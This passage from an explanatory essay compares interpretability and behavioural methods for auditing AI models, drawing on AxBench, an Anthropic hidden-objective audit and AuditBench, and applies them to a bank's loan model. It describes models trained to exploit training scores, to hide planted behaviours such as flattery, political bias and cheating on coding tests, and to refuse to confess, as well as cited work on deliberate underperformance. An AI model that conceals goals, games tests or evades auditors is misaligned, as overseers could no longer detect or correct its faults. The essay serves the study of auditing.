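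In practical tests in 2025, sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods. Wu and colleagues found in *AxBench* that written instructions steered language models better than adjusting sparse-autoencoder features did. Simpler methods were also better at detecting whether a text involved a given concept. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests, including ones phrased differently from the training examples. A linear probe (a weighted sum of the model's raw activations) did better than classifiers built on the features, and the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

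In both cases, the researchers already knew what they wanted to steer or detect, which gives a written instruction or a probe an advantage. These results are weaker evidence about audits, where nobody yet knows what to look for.

### Searching language models for hidden behaviour

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this situation in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring system that developers use during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model. Three teams could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

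The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing answers from the model. They had access to both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which of the two they needed. Four teams and one model are also too few for a general conclusion, and researchers can't rerun the exercise with people who already know the answer.

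In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with a language model as the investigator. They built 56 models for it to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flattered users or agreed with them when they were wrong. Others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, or gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic.

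The models learned these behaviours from either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. The team then trained them not to confess when asked. One form of this training showed them examples of evasive answers, and a tougher form also penalised confessions.

The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. They ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

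| Extra tool | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many attempts to make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many replies with the opening words already fixed | 51.6% |
| Results from a general automated audit | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

For the three most successful tools, a helper model wrote varied prompts and collected the answers. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. The improvement therefore came largely from trying many different inputs, which an auditor can do without looking inside the model.

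Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, but they helped with some models. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever someone mentioned specific laws. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight with the autoencoder, which showed features about regulation and criticism of government. However, it succeeded in 15 with two of the tools that used only prompts.

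The investigator could also have the right evidence and fail to understand it. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. Similarly, the data scientists saw the jump at age 38 and did not ask where it came from.

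### Whether it helps to look inside

The argument for examining a model's internals is strong. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try, and a model could behave well on all of them and still have faults. Marks's fourth team had only messages to work with and failed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators limited to a model's outputs could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. If models become better at hiding faults, evidence from their activations could matter more.

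AuditBench gives only limited support to this argument. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher training, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. These tools did worst on the models that were better at concealment, where they should have been most valuable.

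Prompting tools also did poorly on the hardest models. Among models that had learned from conversations and had the tougher training, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. But asking models to continue unfinished texts worked in over 80% of attempts on models that had learned from documents, probably because the task resembled their training. The same tool might therefore do less well on a model that acquired a fault in another way.

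The benchmark has other limits. The main results come from one base model, and the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that later ones may outperform. The researchers planted each behaviour with short, narrow training, which can leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that develops gradually. Every model tested had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a real auditor who gave a bank ten possible faults might have it investigate nine or more that don't exist.

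For now, the evidence favours starting with behaviour and data. An auditor should run many varied inputs, compare groups of cases and check records against outside sources, and then use internal features to suggest further questions. A suspicion based on a feature still needs a behavioural test, because its label could be wrong. The same order suits the bank's risk model, because its most likely faults, such as an out-of-date debt feed, are in its data. Explainability researchers have paid little attention to data. Only 2% of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed were about tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, compared with 31% on concept-based methods, including sparse autoencoders.

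### What an auditor's success gives the user

The prompting tools in AuditBench don't need activations, but most users could not run them. Someone using a bank's chatbot can type questions but usually can't set the opening words of its reply, make it write their side of the conversation or remove the chat format. Access to activations requires the model's weights, which companies publish for some models but not for many others. Even when a company publishes the weights, it often withholds the training data. Outside auditors depend on the company or a regulator for whatever is missing, and a promise of access that covers only chat would leave them in the position of Marks's fourth team.

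An audit therefore helps users only if other people act on it. Suppose an auditor discovers that the bank's debt records are often three months out of date. If the auditor tells only the developers, they may fix the data feed for future applicants without reversing the refusal of the woman whose debt was already paid. To help her, the bank would have to search its past refusals for old debt records, check them with the lenders and write to the people affected. A public statement that the model "passed an independent audit" would not help her, and could make a loan officer less willing to believe her.

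Users can help auditors in return. In the 2022 experiment, the most effective explanations worked only with a hint about what to look for, and applicants can supply such hints. An auditor who receives one complaint with proof that a debt was paid knows which records to check, and might not have to read 3,000 explanations. The bank would have to pass complaints to its auditors, including complaints that its staff had already settled by overriding the model.
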